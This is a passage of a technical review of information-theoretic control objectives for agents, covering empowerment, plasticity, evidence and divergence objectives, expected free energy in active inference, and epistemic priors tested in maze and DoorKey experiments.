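Millidge and colleagues use the name "generalised empowerment" for something broader. They expand a divergence over inputs after adding both hidden states and actions as latents. One of the resulting terms measures how much future inputs reveal about future hidden states and actions together, beyond what past states and actions would predict. Writing $h$ for the hidden states, the chain rule divides it into

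$$I(x_>;a_>\mid\text{past})+I(x_>;h_>\mid a_>,\text{past}).$$

The first part is APD's version, which has the feedback problem. The second part can be large even when the agent has no control. For example, if the agent watches a hidden coin through a window, each look reveals 1 bit about the coin, and the "empowerment" rises by 1 bit whatever the agent does.

A companion term, which they call latent filtering information, rewards future inputs that give information about the past. In their example, a rat pulls a lever that unlocks one of two doors, then goes to see which door is open. They suggest that such a term may encourage agents to build causal models of their actions. That aim is sensible, but the term rewards information gain rather than control.

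| Quantity | What it measures | Depends on the policy? | Always turning left | Copying coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential empowerment | Most information that a sequence of $k$ actions could carry about the last input | No | 2 bits | 0 |
| Realised empowerment, $k$ steps | Information that the actions do carry about the last input | Yes | 0 | 0 or 1 bit in all |
| APD's generalised empowerment | Information between all future actions and all future inputs | Yes | 0 | 1 bit per step |
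| Generalised empowerment with hidden states | Information that future inputs carry about future states and actions | Yes | 0 | 1 bit per step |
| Directed information from actions to inputs | What actions add to a prediction from earlier inputs | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Its maximum over policies | Most directed information that any policy could achieve | No | 2 bits | 0 |

### Plasticity, the opposite direction

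Abel and colleagues use the information that flows from inputs to actions to measure plasticity, the degree to which observations shape what an agent does. They extend directed information to any two windows of time, so that one can measure an agent partway through its life. They then define empowerment as the most information that any agent in a given set can send from its actions to its observations, and plasticity as the most that any environment in a given set can send from observations to an agent's actions.

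An agent and an environment are formally the same kind of object, a rule that takes the history so far and produces the next symbol. Swapping their names therefore turns empowerment into plasticity, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. In poker, the more chips Alice has, the more ways she can influence Bob, and the more his play can depend on hers.

The conservation law implies a trade-off. For one agent in one environment, over the same two windows, empowerment and plasticity add up to a mutual information, which can't exceed the information that either the actions or the observations can hold. With two possible actions and two possible observations, the sum over ten steps is at most 10 bits. (The printed bound subtracts the endpoints of each window, so it counts one step too few. For a single step it gives 0 bits, although one action can determine one observation.)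 The extreme case in the proof is the copying agent, which repeats the random symbols its environment emits, giving it maximal plasticity and no empowerment.

Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent can't maximise empowerment and plasticity at once and that designers should balance them. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end a hidden coin flip determines whether the light is on, at the other end the lever does, and in the rooms between, control shifts gradually from the coin to the lever. However, the trade-off applies to information that actually flows, not to capacities. An agent in a room with eight working buttons has 3 bits of potential empowerment even while it uses the buttons to copy the outcome of a coin flip. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adaptable agent must give up any potential control. The agent may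 also alternate between the two, since the bound holds only when both are measured over the same time window.

They also state that their definition reduces to the original one when the agent fixes its actions in advance. This holds only if empowerment is measured over the whole sequence of observations, whereas the original definition uses only the last one. The toggled lamp example showed how much the two can differ.

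Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, used the opposite direction, plasticity, as an objective. In an environment with two states and two actions, the policy that maximised it had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. They also prove that the search for the best policy can be limited to deterministic policies, so the zero is not specific to that environment. In a larger test, the agent chose a room where every move led to a random place over a room where its moves worked. The joint divergence also favoured the room with the random lamp, but it rewards varied inputs whether or not the agent reacts to them.

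### What the capacity says about a state

Potential empowerment is harder to compute than realised empowerment, which is what skill-discovery methods maximise. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous settings. They add an account of which states have high capacity and when high capacity is useful.

They change the original definition in two ways. They replace fixed action sequences with skills that react to inputs, and they take the outcome to be the state at a random stopping time, with a discount factor that sets how far ahead that time tends to be. Potential empowerment is then the most information that a skill label could carry about that state. Choosing the labels uniformly does not lower this maximum, because a policy can assign several labels to one behaviour.

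Their main theorem equates this capacity with a radius:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0)=\min_q\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)}\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ contains every distribution of future states that the agent can bring about from $s_0$, and the centre $q$ is the distribution that minimises the largest divergence of any of them from it. At the junction, with a single move, the best centre gives each of the four places a probability of one quarter, so each exit has a divergence of $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits, from the centre.

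The same number also measures time saved. An agent that picks an exit at random on every attempt needs four attempts on average to reach a particular place, while one that commits to the right exit needs one, and the logarithms of these counts again differ by 2 bits. Doorways score highly because an agent there gains a lot by committing to one side or the other. When Ji and colleagues moved the door in small grid worlds, the peak moved with it, at least for long horizons. In another grid, where a key opened extra areas, the agent fetched the key first and then went to the centre of the enlarged space.

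Ji and colleagues prove that a central position helps with tasks the agent doesn't know yet, assuming every state's reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. If rewards are scaled so that their variance equals the number of states, the average reward of the best skill is at least about half the information in nats. For the four places beyond the junction, this lower bound is 0.69, while the true average is 2.06. The bound gets looser as the number of skills grows.

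A higher bound doesn't imply a better state either. Suppose an agent can reliably reach either of two places from a fork. From a junction it can aim at any of three, but it reaches its target only 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The fork has 1 bit of empowerment and the junction has 0.66. But if the rewards of the places are independent, the agent's best choice is worth an average of 0.56 standard deviations at the fork and 0.59 at the junction, so an agent that seeks empowerment goes to the fork and does slightly worse.

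In continuous spaces the link can fail completely. An agent might be able to reach any of a million distinguishable points inside a region the size of a pinhead. Its empowerment would be about 20 bits, but any reward that varies smoothly would be nearly the same at all of them. The link can also fail when rewards are uneven, because an agent may have great control over things that no task depends on. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can therefore choose an interface with many irrelevant settings over one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have. In their simulations of random environments, empowerment and measures based on goals identified the same state as best only about half the time.

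The radius formula also shows why APD does not arrive at potential empowerment, even though a KL divergence appears in both. When APD's target is learned, the agent and the target both reduce the divergence. In the radius formula, only the centre reduces it, by moving as close as it can to the reachable distributions, while the skills increase it by moving as far from the centre as they can.

A designer can still put the capacity into the target as a reward. With $\tau(x)\propto e^{\mathcal{E}(x)}$ and capacity in nats, each state's weight in a deterministic world equals the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach from it. An agent that matched this target would spend four times as long at the junction as in a dead end. It would keep its options open in the original sense, but only because the designer computed the capacity separately and supplied it like any other task reward.

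## Why do some control objectives contain information gain and others not?

Millidge and colleagues sort control objectives into two families and argue that only one makes an agent seek information. Both start from a desire distribution $d(x)$, which specifies the inputs the agent should prefer. An evidence objective maximises $\mathrm{E}[\log d(x)]$, the expected log probability of the agent's inputs under $d$. A divergence objective minimises $\mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,d(x)]$, which brings the whole distribution of the agent's inputs, $p(x)$, close to $d(x)$.

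### Seeking the peak or matching the shape

The two objectives differ only by the input entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,d(x)] = -\mathrm{E}[\log d(x)] - H(x).$$

If a hidden state $z$ lies behind the inputs, that entropy has two parts, $H(x)=H(x\mid z)+I(x;z)$, and the divergence becomes

$$-\mathrm{E}[\log d(x)] - H(x\mid z) - I(x;z).$$

The last term is information gain, and Millidge and colleagues trace information-seeking exploration to it. The middle term is noise, and each bit of it lowers the divergence as much as a bit of information gain does. (Millidge and colleagues' printed equations contain sign errors, one of which makes the most rewarding input the least desired, but correcting them doesn't affect this part of the argument.)

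An evidence objective is indifferent to information for its own sake. The paper concludes instead that it penalises information, because $\mathrm{E}[\log d(x)]$ equals minus the divergence minus the input entropy. But the divergence already contains the input entropy with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. For example, if an agent desires four lamps equally, $\mathrm{E}[\log d(x)]$ is −2 bits whether it lights one at random or always lights lamp 1.

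Millidge and colleagues illustrate the difference between the families with a desire distribution made of two Gaussians, one centred on 1 with variance 1 and the other on 4 with variance 0.4. The agent's inputs also follow two Gaussians, and the agent can freely adjust their means and variances. Under the evidence objective, the agent's distribution shrank to an extremely sharp spike at the mode of the desire distribution. Under the divergence objective, it matched the desire distribution almost exactly. The simulation has no hidden state, so it demonstrates matching but does not test information gain.

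A choice between two lamps shows the same contrast. Suppose the desire distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to lamp 1 and 0.1 to lamp 2, and the agent decides how often to light each. All values except the frequencies are in bits.

| How often the agent lights lamp 1 | Expected log probability | Input entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.737 | 1 | 0.737 |
| 90% | −0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
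| 100% | −0.152 | 0 | 0.152 |

With the evidence objective the agent always lights lamp 1, and with the divergence objective it lights lamp 1 nine times in ten.

### Does this explain probability matching in people?

In some experiments, people choose repeatedly between an option that pays 90 per cent of the time and one that pays 10 per cent. According to Millidge and colleagues, they often choose the worse option about one time in ten, which psychologists call probability matching. If exactly one option pays on each trial, matching wins 82 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for always choosing the better option. Millidge and colleagues argue that matching isn't simply irrational, because minimising a divergence produces it.

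The argument works only if the desired frequencies of the two options equal their payout probabilities. Nothing in the objective makes them equal, because the experiment sets the payout probabilities, while $d(x)$ describes what the person wants. Suppose the person cares about how often they win. If they choose the better option with probability $q$, they win with probability $0.1+0.8q$. If they want to win at least 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is lowest when they always choose the better option. They match the payout probabilities, choosing the better option 90 per cent of the time, only if they want to win exactly 82 per cent of the time.

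Under the divergence objective, matching also requires that the agent can choose at random and that this randomness counts towards the input entropy. But Millidge and colleagues define both objectives as a search over action sequences. In the lamp example, every fixed sequence produces inputs with no entropy, so the best sequence under either objective lights lamp 1 every time.

Millidge and colleagues cite other researchers who explain matching by a search for patterns or by the need to keep learning in case the environment changes. They see their own theory as a mathematical basis for these ideas, but the predictions differ. People who match because they are looking for a pattern should stop once they are convinced that there isn't one, whereas people who match because of a fixed desire distribution should continue. Millidge and colleagues also expect a divergence-minimising agent to do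 slightly worse in simple, stable tasks and better in changing ones, though they don't simulate either case. Their theory is compatible with probability matching, but they have to assume the frequencies that it is meant to explain.

### Control as inference belongs to both families

Control as inference treats the choice of an action as a question about the past: given that the agent got what it wanted, what did it probably do? Maximum entropy reinforcement learning is its best-known form. For a single action with reward $r(a)$, a prior $\tau(a)$ and a policy $\pi(a)$, the method uses the bound

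$$\log\sum_a\tau(a)e^{r(a)}\;\ge\;\mathrm{E}_\pi[r(a)]-\mathrm{KL}[\pi(a)\,\|\,\tau(a)].$$

Millidge and colleagues place it in the evidence family because the left-hand side is the log evidence for the desired result. Its only source of exploration is the randomness of the actions, which they consider too weak for large problems with rare rewards.

The two families can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the agent has one button for each lamp, a uniform prior, and rewards of $\ln 9$ for lamp 1 and 0 for lamp 2. The left-hand side is then $\ln 5$ whatever the agent does, and the right-hand side equals it only when the agent presses button 1 nine times in ten. For any other policy, the right-hand side is lower by the KL divergence of that policy from a 90/10 split. Maximising the bound therefore also minimises a divergence, but over actions instead of inputs. It yields the same matching behaviour,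 so random choice in people can't show which family they belong to.

Millidge and colleagues call KL control the only widely used divergence objective. It differs from control as inference when several actions have the same result. If three buttons light lamp 1 and one lights lamp 2, control as inference gives the buttons weights of 9, 9, 9 and 1, so lamp 1 comes on 96 per cent of the time. An agent that minimises the divergence of its inputs from the target lights lamp 1 90 per cent of the time. KL control could in principle lead to information gain as well, but Millidge and colleagues note that researchers have applied it only where the agent sees the full state.

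### Expected free energy lies between the families

In active inference, an agent gives each plan a score called its expected free energy, where lower is better. With $p(x,z)$ as the inputs and hidden states that the agent predicts under the plan, the score is

$$G=\mathrm{E}[\log p(z)-\log\tau(x,z)].$$

The usual target combines the desire distribution with the agent's own posterior, $\tau(x,z)=d(x)\,p(z\mid x)$. The score then becomes

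$$G=-\mathrm{E}[\log d(x)]-I(x;z),$$

which rewards desired inputs and information gain. Active inference researchers call these two parts extrinsic value and epistemic value. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, also write the same score as a sum of risk and ambiguity, $\mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,d(x)]+H(x\mid z)$. In this form, expected free energy is a divergence objective with a charge for noise.

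We can compare the three objectives by adding a third window to the earlier example of the hidden switch with its clean and dirty windows. The third window is painted over and always shows "on". The agent desires both readings equally. The table gives each objective in bits, where lower is better.

| Objective | Cost | Clean window | Dirty window | Painted window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | $-\mathrm{E}[\log d(x)]$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
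| Expected free energy | $-\mathrm{E}[\log d(x)]-I(x;z)$ | 0.469 | 1 | 1 |
| Divergence | $-\mathrm{E}[\log d(x)]-I(x;z)-H(x\mid z)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only expected free energy ranks the clean window above both others. The divergence objective rewards variety but gives the clean and dirty windows the same score, because the information gain cancels against the control term. Millidge and colleagues conclude that a control objective must be a divergence to produce information-seeking exploration. Expected free energy is a counterexample, since by their own analysis it belongs to neither family.

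They do look for bounds that connect expected free energy to the two families. Expected free energy is an upper bound on the divergence only when the information gain is at most the input entropy, but the printed condition has this inequality reversed. For discrete inputs the correct condition always holds, because no input can carry more information than its own entropy. So if an agent lowers its expected free energy to 0.5 bits, its inputs are within 0.5 bits of the desired distribution. This guarantee can fail for continuous inputs, whose entropy can be negative.

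What counts as information and what counts as noise depends on the model. If the designer adds a second hidden state to the dirty window, such as the position of a speck of dirt that determines each reading, then the reading gives 1 bit of information about where the speck is, and the window's expected free energy falls from 1 to 0. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, uses a definition for fully observed problems in which expected free energy is exactly the divergence between predicted and preferred states. The two are equal there because no noise remains when an agent sees the full state, so every surprise counts as information about the state.

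### Is expected free energy the free energy one expects?

The name suggests an average of variational free energy, the standard objective for perception, over inputs that the agent has yet to receive. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that it is something else. The average is

$$F=\mathrm{E}[\log p(z\mid x)-\log\tau(x,z)],$$

which they call the free energy of the future. It contains the belief after the input, where expected free energy has the belief before it, so $F=G+I(x;z)$. Expected free energy is the average with the information gain subtracted, and they conclude that exploration doesn't follow simply from extending free energy minimisation into the future.

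They go further and hold that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. This depends on the target. With $\tau(x,z)=d(x)\,p(z\mid x)$, $F$ is just the evidence cost, which is indifferent to information. If the preferences concern hidden states instead, so that $\tau(x,z)=\tau(z)\,p(x\mid z)$, then

$$F=\mathrm{KL}[p(z)\,\|\,\tau(z)]+H(x),$$

and every bit of variety in the inputs costs the agent a bit. In the switch example, with both positions equally preferred, such an agent would choose the painted window.

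Their replacement is the free energy of the expected future, the joint divergence between predicted and desired futures. It is APD's quantity applied to future inputs, with the agent's predictions in place of what the environment really delivers. The definitions connect all three:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)] = F-H(x)=G-H(x\mid z).$$

For the clean window with the usual target, $F$ is 1 bit, $G$ is 0.469 bits and the joint divergence is zero.

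The distinction between $F$ and $G$ matters for APD's comparison with active inference. Hafner and colleagues write the joint divergence as expected free energy minus input entropy, $H(x)$, but the expression they label expected free energy is $F$, which has no information bonus. The joint divergence differs from the usual expected free energy, $G$, only by the noise, $H(x\mid z)$, as Kuhn also finds. When they introduce their formula, Hafner and colleagues do attribute the difference to "the conditional input entropy", which would be correct for $G$.

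### Kenny's two approximations

Kenny reaches a similar result by identifying the approximations needed to get from the average free energy to the usual definitions. One approximation treats the agent's belief about the states as unchanged by an input. This alone gives a version of risk plus ambiguity in which the preferences concern hidden states. The version with information gain also requires approximating the model by the agent's posterior multiplied by the preferred distribution of inputs.

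Taken together, the approximations contradict the result, because they make inputs and states independent, which leaves no information to gain. With the clean window, the agent's uncertainty about the switch is 1 bit before it looks and 0.469 bits afterwards. The first approximation assumes that looking teaches the agent nothing, so it replaces 0.469 with 1. The error of 0.531 bits is exactly the information gain, and it enters the formula as the term that rewards looking.

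Without the approximations, Kenny derives $F$, and the joint divergence is $F$ minus the input entropy. He writes that the active inference literature has not used this form of expected free energy, although Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley had described and rejected the same average. He suggests that subtracting the entropy may protect an agent against overconfident predictions in long plans, but says experiments are needed to find out whether it is useful.

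Kenny also prefers the divergence for a practical reason. Standard variational methods update one part of the agent's belief at a time, and no update can increase a KL divergence. Expected free energy has no such guarantee under any definition. But an agent that minimises Kenny's divergence loses the reward for information that made expected free energy attractive. A designer who wants that reward has to add it separately, for instance with an epistemic prior.

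### The case against active inference and the case for it

Karl Friston and Thomas Parr, leading figures in active inference, co-wrote the APD paper, which presents APD as a development of active inference. Hafner and colleagues nevertheless criticize active inference, arguing that it seeks the most probable inputs instead of matching their distribution, that its information gain influences actions but not representations, and that its usual implementations have to score every possible plan.

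The first criticism concerns an agent with nothing left to learn. Its information gain is zero, so its expected free energy reduces to the evidence cost, and the best plan leads to the most probable input. Whether the agent takes that plan depends on how it uses the scores. In Friston and colleagues' description, it draws a plan at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as expected free energy rises. In the example with two lamps, the plans score 0.152 and 3.322 bits, which give probabilities of exactly 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that draws its plans this way matches the desire distribution, at least when each input has only one plan that leads to it. With three buttons for lamp 1, it lights that lamp 96 per cent of the time, as an agent using control as inference does. An agent that always takes the best plan, as in Kuhn's definition, behaves as Hafner and colleagues describe.

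Friston and colleagues have a partial answer on representations, although they don't present it as a reply to APD. They use expected free energy to define a prior over the model's parameters as well as over plans. This prior favours models in which hidden states and outcomes carry a lot of information about each other, so the preference for information also affects what the agent learns.

Planning can take a lot of computation, since an agent that presses one of four buttons ten times has more than a million sequences to score. But this is due to the search method. An agent can instead sample a limited number of plans and refine the best ones, as the agent in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* does.

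Friston and colleagues defend expected free energy on grounds that Kenny doesn't attack. They call it optimal in two senses because it combines Bayesian decision theory, which deals with value, and Lindley's theory of experimental design, which deals with information. They derive its form from a path-integral version of the free energy principle, Friston's broader theory of self-organising systems. This derivation doesn't require approximating an average, and the contradiction Kenny found doesn't arise. The equal weight of information and value then has to come from the derivation, since neither decision theory nor experimental design determines how to weight one against the other.

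They also argue that ordinary reward learning can't reproduce this kind of exploration. The information an input provides depends on what the agent already believes, so no fixed rule can map inputs to informative actions. In their words, "one cannot learn to be curious". This is correct for a rule that uses only the current input. But an agent that plans with its beliefs can seek information to get reward later, which Kuhn shows using a disagreement about a simple maze.

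The maze is a T with a reward of 1 in one arm, a penalty of 1 in the other, and a cue at the bottom that shows which is which. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm once it has entered. A 2022 chapter by Sajid and colleagues reports that an agent maximising expected utility does badly here because it places no value on the cue. Kuhn replies that such an agent would read the cue, because gambling on an arm is worth 0 on average, while reading the cue and then taking the right arm is worth 1. The disagreement depends on which plans the agent considers. If it compares only fixed sequences, "go to the cue, then left" is also worth 0, because the agent can't change its second move after reading the cue. Kuhn's agent chooses an arm after it has read the cue.

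In another version of the maze, the agent can leave an arm after a mistake. Gambling then gives a total reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, while reading the cue first gives 1 for certain. An agent that cares only about the average reward is indifferent between the two, but an agent with a concave utility function, for which each additional unit of reward is worth less than the one before, reads the cue. Kuhn argues that comparisons that give the expected utility agent only a linear function are too narrow, because economists have long used concave ones.

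### A divergence from limited deliberation

Kuhn also derives the divergence objective from economics, without assuming that the agent values variety or information. In information-theoretic bounded rationality, an agent starts from a default distribution $p_0(x)$ over outcomes and pays for every departure from it, because finding a better option takes effort. It maximises

$$\mathrm{E}[U(x)]-\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,p_0(x)],$$

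where $U$ is utility and a larger $\beta$ means cheaper deliberation. The best distribution is $p^*(x)=p_0(x)e^{\beta U(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $U$ and substituting it back turns the objective into

$$\frac1\beta\big(\log Z-\mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,p^*(x)]\big).$$

If $Z$ is constant, the agent maximises its net utility by minimising its divergence from $p^*$. Applying the same steps to inputs and hidden states together gives the joint divergence. Kuhn concludes that a boundedly rational agent behaves like an active inference agent in fully observed problems. In partly observed problems, it also has a reason to keep its inputs noisy, because its objective is lower than expected free energy by $H(x\mid z)$.

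This is another possible explanation for random choice. With an even default and utilities of $\ln 9$ and 0, an agent chooses the better lamp 75 per cent of the time when $\beta=0.5$, 90 per cent when $\beta=1$, and 98.8 per cent when $\beta=2$. If people match probabilities because their deliberation is limited, they should choose the better option more often when thinking is easier.

The derivation requires $Z$ to be the same for every action, and one of Kuhn's examples shows why this matters. A paraglider can try to climb a mountain 1 kilometre high with a 60 per cent chance of success, or one 1.5 kilometres high with a 40 per cent chance. A paraglider who fails ends up in a chasm at height 0. Both options have an average height of 0.6 kilometres and the same outcome entropy. With preferences proportional to $e^{\text{height}}$, an active inference agent is therefore indifferent between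 them, whereas an expected utility maximiser with a concave utility function chooses the lower mountain.

Kuhn's default distribution follows from the chosen action, so $p^*$ should depend on the action too, but Kuhn assumes that it doesn't. If $p^*$ does depend on the action, with utility equal to height and $\beta=1$, $Z$ is 2.03 for the lower mountain and 2.39 for the higher one. The best net utilities are then 0.71 and 0.87 nats, so the boundedly rational agent climbs the higher mountain. The equivalence with the divergence objective therefore holds only when the default is the same for every action.

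## Can the same terms be derived in other ways?

An agent that minimises Kenny's divergence gets no reward for information unless a designer adds one. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) add one while keeping ordinary variational free energy as the objective. They multiply the agent's model by extra factors, called epistemic priors, that make informative plans more probable. Other researchers derive empowerment and skill discovery from principles that don't involve a joint divergence.

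### Putting the information terms into the model

The agent has a model $m(x,z,w,a)$ of future inputs $x$, hidden states $z$, parameters $w$ and actions $a$, and a desire distribution $d(z)$ over hidden states. It also has beliefs $q(x,z,w,a)$ about how the future will go, including what it will do itself. Its free energy is

$$F[q]=\mathrm{E}_q\big[\log q(x,z,w,a)-\log\big(m(x,z,w,a)\,d(z)\,g_1(a)\,g_2(z)\,g_3(x,z)\big)\big].$$

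This is a joint divergence in which the agent's beliefs take the place of the actual distribution. The last three factors are the epistemic priors. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in a revised paper with the same title, define them as

$$\begin{aligned} g_1(a)&\propto\exp\big(H[q(z\mid a)]\big),\\ g_2(z)&\propto\exp\big(-\mathrm{E}_{q(w\mid z)}H[q(x\mid z,w)]\big),\\ g_3(x,z)&\propto\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}[q(w\mid x,z)\,\|\,q(w\mid z)]\big).\end{aligned}$$

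The action prior $g_1$ favours plans that leave the future state uncertain, which the paper interprets as keeping options open. The state prior $g_2$ favours states whose inputs are predictable, and $g_3$ favours inputs that change the agent's beliefs about the parameters.

The proof consists of taking logarithms. The entropy from $g_1$ combines with $-\log d(z)$ to form a KL divergence, and the other two priors each contribute their exponent with the sign reversed. The result is

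$$F[q]=\mathrm{E}_{q(a)}[G(a)]+\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,m]+\text{constant},$$

$$G(a)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[q(z\mid a)\,\|\,d(z)]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,H[q(x\mid z,w)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[q(w\mid x,z)\,\|\,q(w\mid z)]}_{\text{novelty}}.$$

$G$ is a version of expected free energy with preferences over hidden states. The other term is a complexity cost, which penalizes beliefs that differ from what the agent's model predicts. De Vries and colleagues argue that this penalty makes the agent plan as well as its limited computing power allows.

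All three priors contain $q$, so the target changes whenever the agent's beliefs do. Nuijten and colleagues call this a fixed-point problem, because the agent has to find beliefs that are optimal for priors computed from those same beliefs. They report that gradient descent converged reliably in all their tests.

The moving target also affects the "constant" in the formula. Suppose an agent has only one action, a lamp comes on half the time, and the agent wants it on nine times in ten. The correct prediction is 50 per cent. Minimising $F$ gives a belief of 75 per cent if the priors are left unnormalised, and 90 per cent if they are normalised, because the normalising factor depends on $q$ and so isn't constant. Planning researchers call such wishful thinking optimistic inference. A designer can prevent it by fixing $q(x,z,w\mid a)$ to the model's predictions, so that the agent only has to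 choose a plan.

### Derived or inserted?

De Vries and colleagues defend the method partly on theoretical grounds. According to the free energy principle, perception, learning and action all come from minimising variational free energy, so a hand-written search through plans is an awkward addition. Van de Laar and colleagues had earlier proposed a method that avoided the search but used one objective for the past and another for the future. De Vries and colleagues object that software would then need two sets of update rules, while one set is enough with epistemic priors. They also want planning to be interruptible, so that a robot that runs out of time still has a usable answer.

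These are good reasons to want a single objective, but they don't explain why it should contain information gain. Nuijten and colleagues state that they constructed the priors to produce the decomposition, not to express intuitive preferences. The same construction works for any cost $c(a)$. If the designer multiplies the model by $e^{-c(a)}$, the free energy becomes the expected cost plus complexity. Reversing the sign of the exponent in $g_3$ would produce an agent that avoids learning, by equally ordinary variational inference. The theorem is useful because it shows that variational methods can minimise expected free energy, but the information seeking comes from the priors.

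De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, offers a deeper justification for exploration. When many small active inference agents combine into a larger one, their random fluctuations average out, and the larger agent responds to its inputs almost deterministically. Its remaining uncertainty is then about the environment, so it acts to reduce it. De Vries regards exploration as emerging from this nesting and says that epistemic priors have a similar effect.

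The last step of the argument is incomplete. A thermostat also responds deterministically, but it never explores. An agent that knows its uncertainty is about the environment has no reason to reduce it unless its objective rewards doing so or the knowledge will be useful later. De Vries gets that reward from expected free energy, and the paper has no experiment in which nesting produces exploration.

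### How much information seeking do the priors add?

The answer changed between versions. In 2025, de Vries and colleagues used $H[q(x\mid z)]$ in the state prior, which is the whole uncertainty of the input in a given state, including the part that the unknown parameter explains. The ambiguity penalty then cancels the novelty reward exactly:

$$H(x\mid z)-I(x;w\mid z)=H(x\mid z,w).$$

Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, noticed that the state prior and the prior on inputs collapse into one. They showed that, with the priors applied at each time step, their total effect is to add

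$$\sum_t H(x_t\mid z_t,w)-H(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_t)$$

to the free energy. The agent pays for inputs it can't predict even when it knows the state and the parameters, and earns a reward for unpredictable changes of state. No separate reward for learning remains. The 2026 paper uses $H[q(x\mid z,w)]$ in the state prior, so the novelty term survives.

The hidden switch with its clean, dirty and painted windows shows the difference. If the switch is an unknown parameter and the agent has no preference between windows, the expected free energies in bits, excluding the risk they share, are as follows, where lower is better.

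| State prior | Clean window | Dirty window | Painted window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | 0.469 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 version | −0.062 | 1 | 0 |

With the 2025 priors, the agent chooses the painted window and learns nothing. With the 2026 priors, it narrowly prefers the clean window, but if that window's accuracy drops from 90 to 85 per cent, it chooses the painted one.

De Vries leaves out the parameters and keeps the earlier state prior, arguing that inputs with low entropy given the state are highly informative. The painted window is a counterexample because its reading is perfectly predictable but carries no information. The problem comes from placing preferences on hidden states. De Vries and colleagues also give a version of expected free energy with preferences over inputs. This version ranks the clean window first, and they note that a similar derivation applies to this version.

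### Two mazes and a locked door

Nuijten and colleagues tested the 2026 priors in three simulated environments against two free energy objectives that have no epistemic priors. One is a form of KL control, and the other adds a correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2024) meant to stop a planner from counting on lucky outcomes. Where possible, Nuijten and colleagues also ran standard expected free energy planning, which scores fixed sequences of actions, and Sophisticated Inference, which searches through the beliefs the agent might hold later.

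The T-maze is like the one Kuhn discusses, except that the agent can move only between neighbouring places, so reading the cue takes extra steps. In the Reactivity Maze, one of two locations is the right goal, and a cue again shows which one. A knob with settings from 0 to 4 determines how often the agent's moves work. At 4 they always work, and at lower settings the agent may fall into a safe place from which it can't leave. With the knob at 4, the reward is 1 for ending at the right goal and -1 for ending at a wrong location. The reward for ending in the safe place is 0.33. After reading the cue, the agent lands at a random location, so its next move has to depend on where it is.

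In the third environment, DoorKey-8x8 from the MiniGrid suite, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers reduced its view from 7×7 cells to 3×3. They ran 200 episodes in each maze and 100 in DoorKey.

| Method | T-maze: success | Reactivity Maze: success | Reactivity Maze: mean reward | DoorKey: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 89% |
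| KL control | 48% | 0% | 0.33 | 4% |
| KL control with planning correction | 52% | 17% | 0.18 | 89% |
| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 | not run |
| Standard expected free energy planning | 100% | 61% | 0.56 | not run |

In the T-maze, the three methods with information terms read the cue in every episode, and the other two never did. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that epistemic priors are necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. The priors are clearly sufficient in this maze, but they are necessary only for the kinds of plan the paper compares. Neither objective without the priors can represent "read the cue, then go where it points", because its planned actions don't depend on what the cue shows. As Kuhn argued about a similar maze, a reward maximiser that can plan this way also reads the cue.

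The T-maze also can't show whether an agent seeks information or avoids noise. In the agent's model, the cue is the only place where the reading isn't random once the reward's location is known. The 2025 priors would therefore favour the cue by 1 bit, even though they contain no net reward for learning, and the 2026 priors favour it by 2 bits. If the other places always gave the same reading, the 2025 advantage would disappear and the 2026 advantage would fall to 1 bit.

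The Reactivity Maze provides better evidence on a different question, whether an agent should evaluate fixed plans or policies that react to its state. Agents using standard expected free energy planning read the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes. Nuijten and colleagues explain that this planning method scores each action sequence separately, so it undervalues a first move whose benefit depends on the agent adapting its next move. Their method can calculate the best action for each state from a joint belief over states and actions.

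In DoorKey, adding the priors did not improve the success rate, and the agent took 30.7 steps on average, compared with 27.3 with the planning correction alone. According to the paper, the agent sees the key and door as it moves around, so it has little need to look for information separately. The DoorKey experiment does show that the method can run in a larger environment. A full table of beliefs for the small T-maze has 180,256 entries with a horizon of four steps. Splitting the beliefs by time step makes the number of entries grow in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially, which allowed the agent to plan 20 steps ahead in DoorKey. The other two planners, as implemented, have to list every state and input, which is impossible in DoorKey.

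### Learning the model while planning

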